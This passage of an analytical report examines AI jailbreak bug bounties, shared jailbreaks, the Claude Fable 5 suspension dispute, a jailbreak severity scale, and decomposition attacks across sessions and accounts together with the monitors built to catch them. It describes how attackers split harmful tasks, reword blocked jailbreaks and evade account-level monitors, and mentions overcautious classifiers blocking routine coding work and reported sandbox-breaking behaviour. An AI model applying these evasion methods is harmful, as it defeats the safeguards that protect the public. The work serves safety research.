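From GPT-5 onwards, the prompt also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation systems (OpenAI, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the number of questions and no longer listed a prize for using several prompts, though OpenAI could still make smaller awards for partial success. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the prize.

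OpenAI chooses the entrants for all of these bounties, partly from a list of red-teamers it already trusts, and requires them all to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the first three, the agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message.

OpenAI reports no results in any of the four announcements, nor does it say how many people entered, how many hours they spent or whether anyone won. It might have doubled the prize because nobody had succeeded or because it wanted more people to try, so the increase does not show whether anyone had succeeded.

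These bounties also started after release. ChatGPT agent was already available when OpenAI invited applications, and testing of GPT-5 began 40 days after launch. Entrants' findings could improve the safeguards later but could not inform the decision to release either model.

### What a very large crowd finds

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, AISI and Gray Swan ran a challenge in which thousands of people attacked 22 AI models. Participants tried to make AI agents break specific rules, for example by leaking a secret or using a simulated tool for something forbidden, rather than search for universal jailbreaks. The challenge covered 44 of these behaviours, and the organisers hid the models' names during the contest.

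Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to break the models and succeeded 62,000 times, a rate of about 3.4%. They broke every model many times. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per success.

The most robust model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on, failed in 1.47% of chats (roughly one in 68), while the least robust, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, failed in 6.49% (roughly one in 15). The gap matters to one person with only a few hours, but it made little difference with a crowd of this size, because even the most robust model failed 1,613 times.

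Five people tied for first place with 924 different successes each. Gray Swan does not explain the tie, but 924 is 21 times 44, so the most likely explanation is that all five got all 44 behaviours from 21 of the models and could not score any higher.

These results can't be compared directly with those of the classifier bounties, because making an agent break one rule is closer to a narrow jailbreak and the challenge did not test classifiers for weapons questions. The challenge does show that when a narrow jailbreak is enough for each success, a large crowd can find one for almost everything on the list.

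### What bounties leave out

A bounty measures how hard a chosen group of people found a particular task for a particular reward. Real attackers may have different skills, attempt different tasks and seek different rewards.

Anthropic selected the entrants to its closed bounty for their experience, available time and "demonstrated ethical judgment", and turned away almost half the applicants. This screening is sensible when the task is to extract weapons information, but it excludes the people whose behaviour the test is meant to predict, and probably some talented people without a track record. The post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a test environment where people without a track record could prove themselves.

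Most entrants win little or nothing. Anthropic calculated that its top reward at the time, $26,000, would work out to $520 an hour for a skilled red-teamer who needed 50 hours. Averaged over all participants' time, however, the closed bounty paid about $20 an hour and the public demonstration about $15. Someone who could earn more from ordinary security work has little financial reason to enter unless they are confident of winning.

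There is little public evidence of what a criminal would pay for the same jailbreak. Anthropic hires companies to watch black markets for jailbreaks, so it may have some idea. In one respect, a criminal buyer has more to gain than a bounty hunter, because the developer pays once for a jailbreak and then tries to block it, whereas a criminal can use it or sell it repeatedly until somebody notices. But most people who enjoy breaking models would presumably never sell to a terrorist, so their realistic alternative to a bounty is to post the jailbreak online for credit.

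The secrecy rules make that alternative more attractive. Participants in Anthropic's permanent programme may say that they took part, but they can't discuss the questions or the classifiers, and they need the company's permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. There are good reasons not to publish a working route to weapons information, but a fixed jailbreak is less dangerous, and researchers whose careers depend on publications give up a lot by signing. Outsiders also can't check how a developer judged the reports it rejected.

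People who were turned down or never applied may keep what they find to themselves for fear of legal trouble, because only accepted entrants have permission to attack the model. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) provides a form on which anyone can report a universal jailbreak for biological threats, but using it means telling the company that they got its model to discuss biological weapons. It is hard to know how many people stay silent for that reason.

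The choice of questions affects the result too. In the closed bounty, only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. With easier questions, the same people might have found a universal jailbreak against the same classifiers. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that an attacker would need answered.

They also roughly estimate how much partial success would help an attacker. They assume that a weapons project has many steps and that the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, the rate their best entrant achieved. If every step needs a detailed answer, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The researchers, who also give some weight to partial answers, conclude that the classifiers could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude. The estimate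 depends on the steps being independent and equally difficult. An attacker who finds the missing answers in a textbook, or asks another model, would do much better.

Some failures lie outside the scope of these bounties. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from a tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to models they were not allowed to use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key gave access to one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks without classifiers to block biology requests. A bounty hunter attacking the classifiers could not have found this failure, because this access route did not use them. Anthropic excludes technical flaws in its systems from its jailbreak bounty and directs people who find them to a separate reporting channel.

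### The case for bounties

HackerOne argues that outside researchers find flaws that internal teams miss. It makes money from bounties, but the results support its claim. Entrants found a software bug that let flagged answers through, one universal jailbreak in the demonstration, and five more in the later programmes.

Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 an hour, for 4,720 hours of work from 183 people with different backgrounds. A team of five would need about six months of full-time work to match those hours, and would probably try a narrower range of ideas.

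Bounty findings can also improve later safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues tested new classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges written by human red-teamers whose attempts had not been used to train those classifiers. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would also run its offline monitors on bounty traffic to measure how often they detect someone getting past the live classifiers. Such tests are difficult with real attackers because the developer doesn't know who they are.

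Bounties also give evaluators more time. Unlike a test before release, a permanent bounty on the live classifiers lasts as long as attackers have access, and people who have practised on the old classifiers can test each new one. Whether they keep searching depends on the prize, because as the safeguards improve, entrants have to put in more hours for the same $35,000 or $50,000.

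## Shared jailbreaks after release and the Claude Fable 5 case

Someone who posts a jailbreak online instead of reporting it for a bounty spreads the cost of one search over everyone who uses it.

Suppose a universal jailbreak takes S hours to find, and anyone who hears of it needs another a hours to get it working. If N attackers search separately, each spends S hours. If one of them finds it and tells the rest, the average time per attacker is roughly:

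S/N + a

In one of Anthropic's bounties on Claude Opus 4, finding a universal jailbreak took about 100 hours. If a thousand attackers each had to find one independently at that rate, it would take them 100,000 hours in total. If one person finds a jailbreak and shares it, and each attacker needs 15 minutes to get it working, the total is about 350 hours, or 21 minutes per attacker. If the jailbreak took ten times as long to find, the average would rise only to 75 minutes.

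Sharing a narrow jailbreak saves less, because it only helps people who want the same thing as its finder.

On the day a model is released, attackers can also try every technique that worked on older models. If they have 300 techniques, and each has an independent 1% chance of still working after the developer's improvements, there is a 95% chance that at least one works. The real chance is lower when the techniques resemble one another, because a single fix can block many of them. Evaluators can test the published techniques before release, so attackers gain most from those that circulate privately.

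### Sharing in ChatGPT's first year

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed history of jailbreak sharing. They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mostly on users' tags, which they found reliable when they checked a sample by hand.

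Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They produced nine each on average and contributed about 18% of the jailbreaks.

The researchers also identified 131 groups of similar jailbreak prompts, which they called "communities". There were therefore far fewer separate ideas than prompts. By Anderson's reasoning about bugs, this is encouraging for developers.

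The five most effective jailbreaks succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days. But the test covered 13 kinds of forbidden question, many of them fairly mild. Political lobbying was the easiest topic to get answers on across the six models tested. The 95% figure is therefore poor evidence of how well people could get help with weapons.

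After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on November 6, 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks had a success rate below 10%. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. But light rewording raised the success rate of the most effective jailbreaks from 48% to 86%. The update apparently blocked familiar wording more than the ideas behind it, so people who shared jailbreaks could repair them easily.

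### Old techniques on newer models

0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems and promotes its own scanning software, keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and runs all of them against each new model. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5 within hours of its release. 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing, so the true number for that model could be higher.

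These are a vendor's figures, and they are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the catalogue, the harmful requests used or the standard for success. Anthropic reported at launch that an outside partner had tried 30 public techniques on Fable 5 with harmful cybersecurity requests, and that none of them got the model to help. Both results could be true if 0DIN's 11 jailbreaks worked on subjects that Anthropic's strongest classifiers don't cover. The fall from 130 to 11 is more informative than the 11 itself, provided 0DIN judged all three models the same way.

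An academic test also found that old techniques rarely work on newer models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from fraud and malware to copyright infringement. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed.

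| Method | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite of the request | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Automated search that adapts to the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed templates elicited 17 harmful answers from Fable 5 in 46,956 attempts. The automated search did far better without a human expert, usually succeeding within one or two rounds of revision.

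Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst. Franco warns that he used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so some of the difference may come from a better attacker.

None of these figures measure universal jailbreaks, since each success is a separate prompt that got one harmful answer. They do suggest that attackers will in future share programs that search for prompts instead of the prompts themselves. People can already share Franco's software this way, because it is open source and runs on freely available models. Each user has to pay for computing time but needs little skill, and blocking one prompt does little to stop the program from finding another.

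### Testing Fable 5 before release

Claude Fable 5 has the best-documented history of jailbreak claims of any recent model. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity could use Mythos 5.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's teams had spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which the statement describes as a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities.

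About 1,000 of those hours came from a bug bounty. SC Media reports that entrants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each working on only one task. In a separate internal test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get help with simple offensive tasks. It succeeded 5.4% of the time with Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time with Opus 4.8.

If all the testing came to 3,000 hours, the rate of universal jailbreaks could still be as high as one every 1,000 hours, by the rule of three. Longer tests might have found one, since Anthropic acknowledged at launch that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial testing window.

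Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If only 2,000 of them had each spent five hours trying to jailbreak it in the first three days after release, their combined 10,000 hours would probably have exceeded all the testing done before release.

### From release to suspension

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs how the model went offline three days after its release. The table combines Axios' account with Anthropic's. All times are US Eastern.

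| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| June 9–11 | A well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, claims to have broken it |
| June 11, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers have found |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at Anthropic |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control directive |
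| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

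The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. The source at Anthropic said the government gave no details of the threat when it called at 1 p.m. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company said officials had not objected.

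### Pliny's claim

Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5 and obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The evidence was screenshots and what Pliny said was the model's system prompt, its standing instructions from Anthropic.

Anthropic rejected the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent usage, it said, had found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to obtain dangerous content. Anthropic accepted that Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, but called this a longstanding weakness of nearly all language models and said the separate classifiers had not failed.

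Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a "jailbreak". Getting a model to answer after it has refused defeats one safeguard, so in the ordinary sense Pliny probably did jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic reserved the word for attacks that also defeat the classifiers and provide meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Screenshots are weak evidence of that kind of success, especially since blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 and a user may get answers from both models. But only Anthropic can see its usage records, so outsiders cannot check its review.

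The leaked system prompt matters less. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat their disclosure as a security problem.

Hall writes that Pliny's jailbreak led to the government's directive. Axios and Anthropic both trace the directive to Amazon's report instead, and Axios had sources familiar with the calls.

### Amazon's report

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The bypass led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Sources told Axios that Amazon had told officials the bypass gave access to capabilities that threatened national security. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon would not discuss the details publicly.

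Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. According to her fuller account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request. They then made an everyday programming request and turned the results into test scripts by hand in several steps.

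On June 12, Anthropic said it had seen the technique identify a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that the government had described its evidence only verbally. On June 30, Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had bypassed the safeguards and that the model had also produced the exploit code. It still maintained that the technique had only given access to routine defensive work.

Its main evidence was that weaker models could do the same things. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. These particular answers therefore gave an attacker little that other models did not already offer.

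Whether the safeguards worked as intended is a separate question. Anthropic later published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. Finding flaws that other models can also find is a low-risk activity on that list, and the classifiers block much of it only as a precaution. Exploit development is in a higher-risk category that they are supposed to block. If the code Amazon obtained counts as an exploit, the classifiers failed to block something they should have. If it was only a script for testing a patch, as Moussouris's account suggests, it is less clear whether they failed.

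Amazon's examples also don't show how dangerous the technique was. Weaker models can find known and planted flaws too, so the results would have looked the same whether the technique unblocked all of Fable 5's abilities or only ordinary ones. Testing the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find would reveal more.

Officials were thinking about those rarer abilities. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the shutdown by moving to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Anthropic countered that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would halt nearly all releases. It accepted that the government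 should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The dispute may also have been partly about tone. Willison quotes a report in which a source close to the administration said restoring access might simply require a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The model may still give information in a very small share of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

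The 99% block rate is for one technique. In 2023, light rewording revived jailbreaks that OpenAI had mostly blocked. Anthropic says its classifier targets the behaviour and not just the wording, which should make it harder to evade, but the 99% figure does not measure how well it blocks variations of the technique.

The new classifier also has little practical effect on an attacker in this case, because requests that Fable 5 blocks go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. The classifier is more valuable if the technique would also have unblocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

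The new classifier flags more harmless requests from ordinary users during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive. Overcautious classifiers had also hindered independent testers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 before the suspension because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

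According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, government experts praised safeguards that the government had found inadequate on June 12. But Anthropic reported this judgment while trying to restore confidence in its product. Without CAISI's own account of what it tested and for how long, the quotation adds little to the red-teaming results.

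### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the episode had escalated partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate jailbreaks. In July, it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

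The rating adds up scores on four axes. The right-hand column applies them to public accounts of Amazon's technique.

| Axis | What raises the score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have | None, if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right |
| Breadth | It works on more targets and types of attack | Several flaws, but a limited kind of task |
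| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes less effort and less skill with language models | Reduced by the manual work involved |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain it more easily | High, because the request was an everyday one |

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, the lowest rating, however easy it is to find or use. On Anthropic's evidence, the finding that took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks would receive this rating.

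The reason for this rule is mathematical. If each extra point on an axis multiplies risk by a fixed amount, adding points means multiplying the risks. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities adds no risk, whatever the other factors are.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time, before any other tool could, would get a serious rating. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would be rated CJS-0.

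A jailbreak's severity rating depends on what else is available to attackers, so it can fall when another developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards. The lower rating is correct as a measure of added risk, since attackers could use the other model instead. But if every developer reasons this way, each can rate its own jailbreaks as minor by pointing to the others' models, even as attackers' overall abilities grow.

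Reviewers can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it if a jailbreak has no near-term fix or becomes worse when combined with other known weaknesses. In Amazon's case, an official worried about Mythos-level abilities could have argued that easy test examples made the capability gain look smaller than it was, and asked for a higher level until further tests were done.

The discoverability score depends partly on whether a jailbreak has been shared. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work and that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, while one that is already public gets the maximum. A jailbreak's rating can therefore jump on the day someone posts it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

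The scale would be more persuasive if someone other than the developer did the scoring. Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which it argued that the jailbreak was minor, and the rule about capability gain supports that argument. Amazon's involvement in the drafting helps a little, since Amazon had taken the opposite view in June.

### Fable 5 and its successors since July

By December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or its successors, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic said on June 30 that it knew of none for Fable 5 but that expert researchers were still looking. FAR.AI also found none when it ran 1,500 fixed attacks on Fable 5. Pliny made a further claim on July 24 that remains unverified.

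The absence of a public jailbreak is some evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find, but it is weakened because people who find them often keep them private. Suppose attackers spent 100,000 hours on a model and one in ten of the universal jailbreaks they found became public. If none had become public, the 95% upper limit on the discovery rate would be one universal jailbreak every 3,333 hours. That is less than a third of the limit from 3,000 hours of testing before release, but at that rate attackers would still have found 30 universal jailbreaks that nobody has published.

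The safeguards have also changed with each version, so months without a public jailbreak of Fable 5 are weak evidence that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, will resist jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

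Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. This is possible if the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and most of the requests they no longer block were probably harmless. But a smaller safety margin leaves less room for error. Franco's results also suggest that Fable 5.1 may have been easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, at least outside the areas with the strongest classifiers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of the system card, notes "noticeable slippage" on some of Anthropic's own safeguard tests, though not enough to worry him.

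## Splitting a harmful task across sessions and accounts

An attacker who can't find a jailbreak, or download someone else's, can try decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and combining the answers. If the developer would allow each request from anybody, the attacker can succeed even when every safeguard works as intended.

### The formal model

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, describe an attacker with two models. A strong model with safeguards refuses the harmful task, X. A weak model without safeguards is willing to do X but not able to. The attacker then takes four steps:

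1. Split X into subtasks x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ.
2. Send each subtask to the strong model, in separate conversations if necessary.
3. Collect the answers y₁, y₂, ..., yₙ.
4. Combine the answers into a solution to X, by hand or with the weak model.

The uplift is the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes this way, minus the share that the weak model completes alone.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, give a more exact condition for success. They treat a task as a set I of necessary pieces, and write Cap(B) for the pieces that a good answer to request B provides. The attack succeeds when the answers cover the whole set:

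I ⊆ Cap(B₁) ∪ Cap(B₂) ∪ ... ∪ Cap(Bₙ)

No single request may cover I, and the service must be willing to answer each request on its own.

Checking single requests can't prevent this, as a harmless example shows. Suppose a school's chatbot has a rule against solving homework problems, and the problem is how much paint a room needs. The chatbot refuses a pupil who asks outright, so the pupil asks three questions in separate chats: the total area of four walls 5 metres long and 2.5 metres high, how many square metres a litre of paint covers, and how many coats new plaster needs. The answers are 50, 10 and 2, so the room needs 50 × 2 / 10 = 10 litres.

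A decorator might ask the same three questions word for word. A check that reads one request at a time gets identical text from both people, so it can't refuse the pupil without refusing the decorator too. A better classifier would not help, because only the pupil's other requests and use of the answers distinguish the pupil from the decorator.

### How well decomposition works

To measure uplift, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues needed questions that strong models refuse to answer and that are too hard for weak models. They used GPT-4.1 to turn existing questions into 4,800 harder and more harmful multiple-choice questions. They kept the 4,042 for which three strong models that didn't refuse gave the same answer, then narrowed these to the 1,227 that Claude Sonnet models refused. From this set, they kept 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong, along with some cybersecurity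 questions.

The table gives the share of the biology questions that attackers got right with up to 12 calls to the strong model per question. The last column is for the researchers' improved version of decomposition.

| Strong model | Direct question | Best jailbreak tested | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
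| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |

Decomposition was about as effective as the best jailbreak on most models and far more effective on GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. Splitting questions that a model would answer directly made the results worse. The gain on harmful questions therefore came from avoiding refusals rather than from additional reasoning time.

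These percentages are rough. With 50 questions, a score of 51% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The researchers used agreement among models to decide which answers were correct. They also chose questions that weak models had failed, so the uplift would be smaller on easier ones. Picking the right option in a multiple-choice test is also much easier than carrying out a project.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with invoices or falsifying audit records, set in a simulated company. They generated the tasks from 101 templates written by hand. Each template is a diagram of steps that depend on one another, and no single step completes the harm.

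GPT-4o split each task into six subtasks on average. The agents received the subtasks one at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, as if each came from a different account. A split task counted as refused if the agent refused any of its parts.

| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 88–96% | 6–17% |
| Completed by the same six agents | At most 3% | 43–68% |
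| Refused by Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% |
| Completed by Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16% | 32% |

When an agent failed to complete a split task, it was usually because it made a mistake with the tools. Refusals accounted for at most 32% of the failures. A small Llama model with its refusals removed attempted every unsplit task but completed none, so the attacks needed the stronger agents' abilities.

Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the subtasks to three classifiers known as guard models, which labelled about 97% of them harmless. These labels were mostly correct, as a human check of 150 subtasks confirmed the harmless labels in 95% to 99% of cases. If a guard model passes 97% of subtasks and its flags are independent, all six parts of a typical task pass 83% of the time (0.97^6).

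The simulated company could have looked for the combined result in its own databases and files, since all the subtasks changed them. A developer whose model only answers questions cannot do this, because it never sees the attacker combine the answers.

### Monitoring a conversation or an account

Stateful monitoring evaluates each request together with earlier ones. In the simplest version, a second model reads the whole conversation after every message and rates how suspicious it is. If the rating reaches a threshold, the system blocks the conversation or sends it to a reviewer. Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed using small, cheap models as monitors and built a dataset of split tasks to test them (*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, 2025).

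Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, independently tested Chen and colleagues' monitoring prompts and several alternatives. They turned 582 harmful and 583 harmless split tasks from the dataset into full conversations with a simulated agent, and allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless ones. They also recorded whether the first flag came in time, meaning after the agent first committed to something harmful but no later than the action that completed the harm.

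| What the monitor does | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag in the right period |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| Chen and colleagues' basic prompt | 94% | 14% |
| Chen and colleagues' prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 95% | 26% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts suspicious passages, then judges them | 93% | 50% |

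The two columns can reflect different thresholds, since the researchers chose the best permitted threshold for each measure.

Reading the whole conversation clearly helped. But the monitor that read one message at a time still caught 78% of the harmful conversations, so many of these tasks were not well hidden. The subtasks in DecompBench would probably be harder to detect, because guard models and people mostly rated them harmless.

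Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often during harmless preparatory steps. An early flag still stops an attack, but the same monitor would probably interrupt people whose projects never become harmful. In another test, the agent refused as soon as the conversation turned harmful, so there was nothing left to stop. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations.

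Rereading the whole conversation after each message also takes more compute as the conversation grows. For 20 messages of equal length, a monitor that does this processes 210 messages' worth of text (1 + 2 + ... + 20), while one that reads each message once processes 20. Using a small model keeps the amount of compute manageable, and storing earlier computations can avoid some of the work.

An attacker can avoid a conversation-level monitor by starting a new chat for each subtask. To catch this, the developer needs to keep a record for the whole account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tried a monitor that read each user's latest requests, but attackers could push suspicious requests out of view by sending many harmless ones. Their next monitor kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and used a language model to judge them together.

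A detector's AUC is the chance that it rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A coin toss would score 0.5. Llama-3-70B's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when it judged users' records instead of single sequences of requests, while a smaller guard model's rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Attackers who sent enough harmless requests could still cause many false alarms with every detector tested.

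### Monitoring across accounts

If the attacker uses a different account for each subtask, no account's history contains the whole task. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares requests from all users as they arrive. It works in five steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score.
2. Another model converts the conversation into a list of numbers, so that conversations about similar things have similar numbers.
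3. The system adds the conversation to the most similar existing group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
4. Each group keeps its most suspicious conversations and discards duplicates.
5. If the new request is suspicious enough, or the group has built up enough moderate suspicion, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to block the request.

The system compares each request with a summary of each group, because comparing it with every previous conversation would be too slow. Only a few requests reach the last step, so about 99% take hardly any longer than with a standard monitor.

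To test the monitor, the researchers built an attack in which an open-weight model acted as supervisor and gave GPT-5.2 agents narrow tasks under separate accounts. The supervisor solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises by itself. With the agents' help it solved 37% to 40% of them, although no agent knew the full objective. The researchers then hid these attacks among harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests.

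| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The cross-account monitor was modestly better at both levels of traffic, but it still missed about a third of the attacks in the harder setting. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

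The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak under different accounts. Reuse saves attackers time, but it gives a cross-account monitor more examples to match.

### False alarms when attackers are rare

Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, and a monitor catches every attacker but flags 0.1% of innocent users. Among a million users, it flags one attacker and about 1,000 innocent people. So only about one flag in 1,000 is correct, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of users correctly.

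In general, if p is the share of users who are attackers, f the false-alarm rate and d the share of attackers the monitor detects, then:

innocent users flagged per attacker caught = f(1 − p) / (pd)

If the monitor catches only half the attackers, it flags about 2,000 innocent users for each attacker it catches. If the 1.5% false-positive rate in Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' harder test applied to users, a monitor would flag about 15,000 innocent users for every attacker in the population. At the 10% rate allowed in Pramod and colleagues' test, it would flag about 100,000.

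Those published rates are per conversation, so frequent users face a higher risk of a false alarm. If each conversation has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, someone who has 100 conversations has a 9.5% chance of at least one.

A flag can lead to a review instead of a ban. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of the 1,000 innocent users, finding one attacker takes about 170 hours of work. That could be worthwhile to stop a biological weapon but not most fraud. A second automated check that wrongly flags 1% of innocent users would reduce the 1,000 to ten, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's. Two language models given the same conversation may well make the same mistakes.

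### When the developer cannot link the accounts

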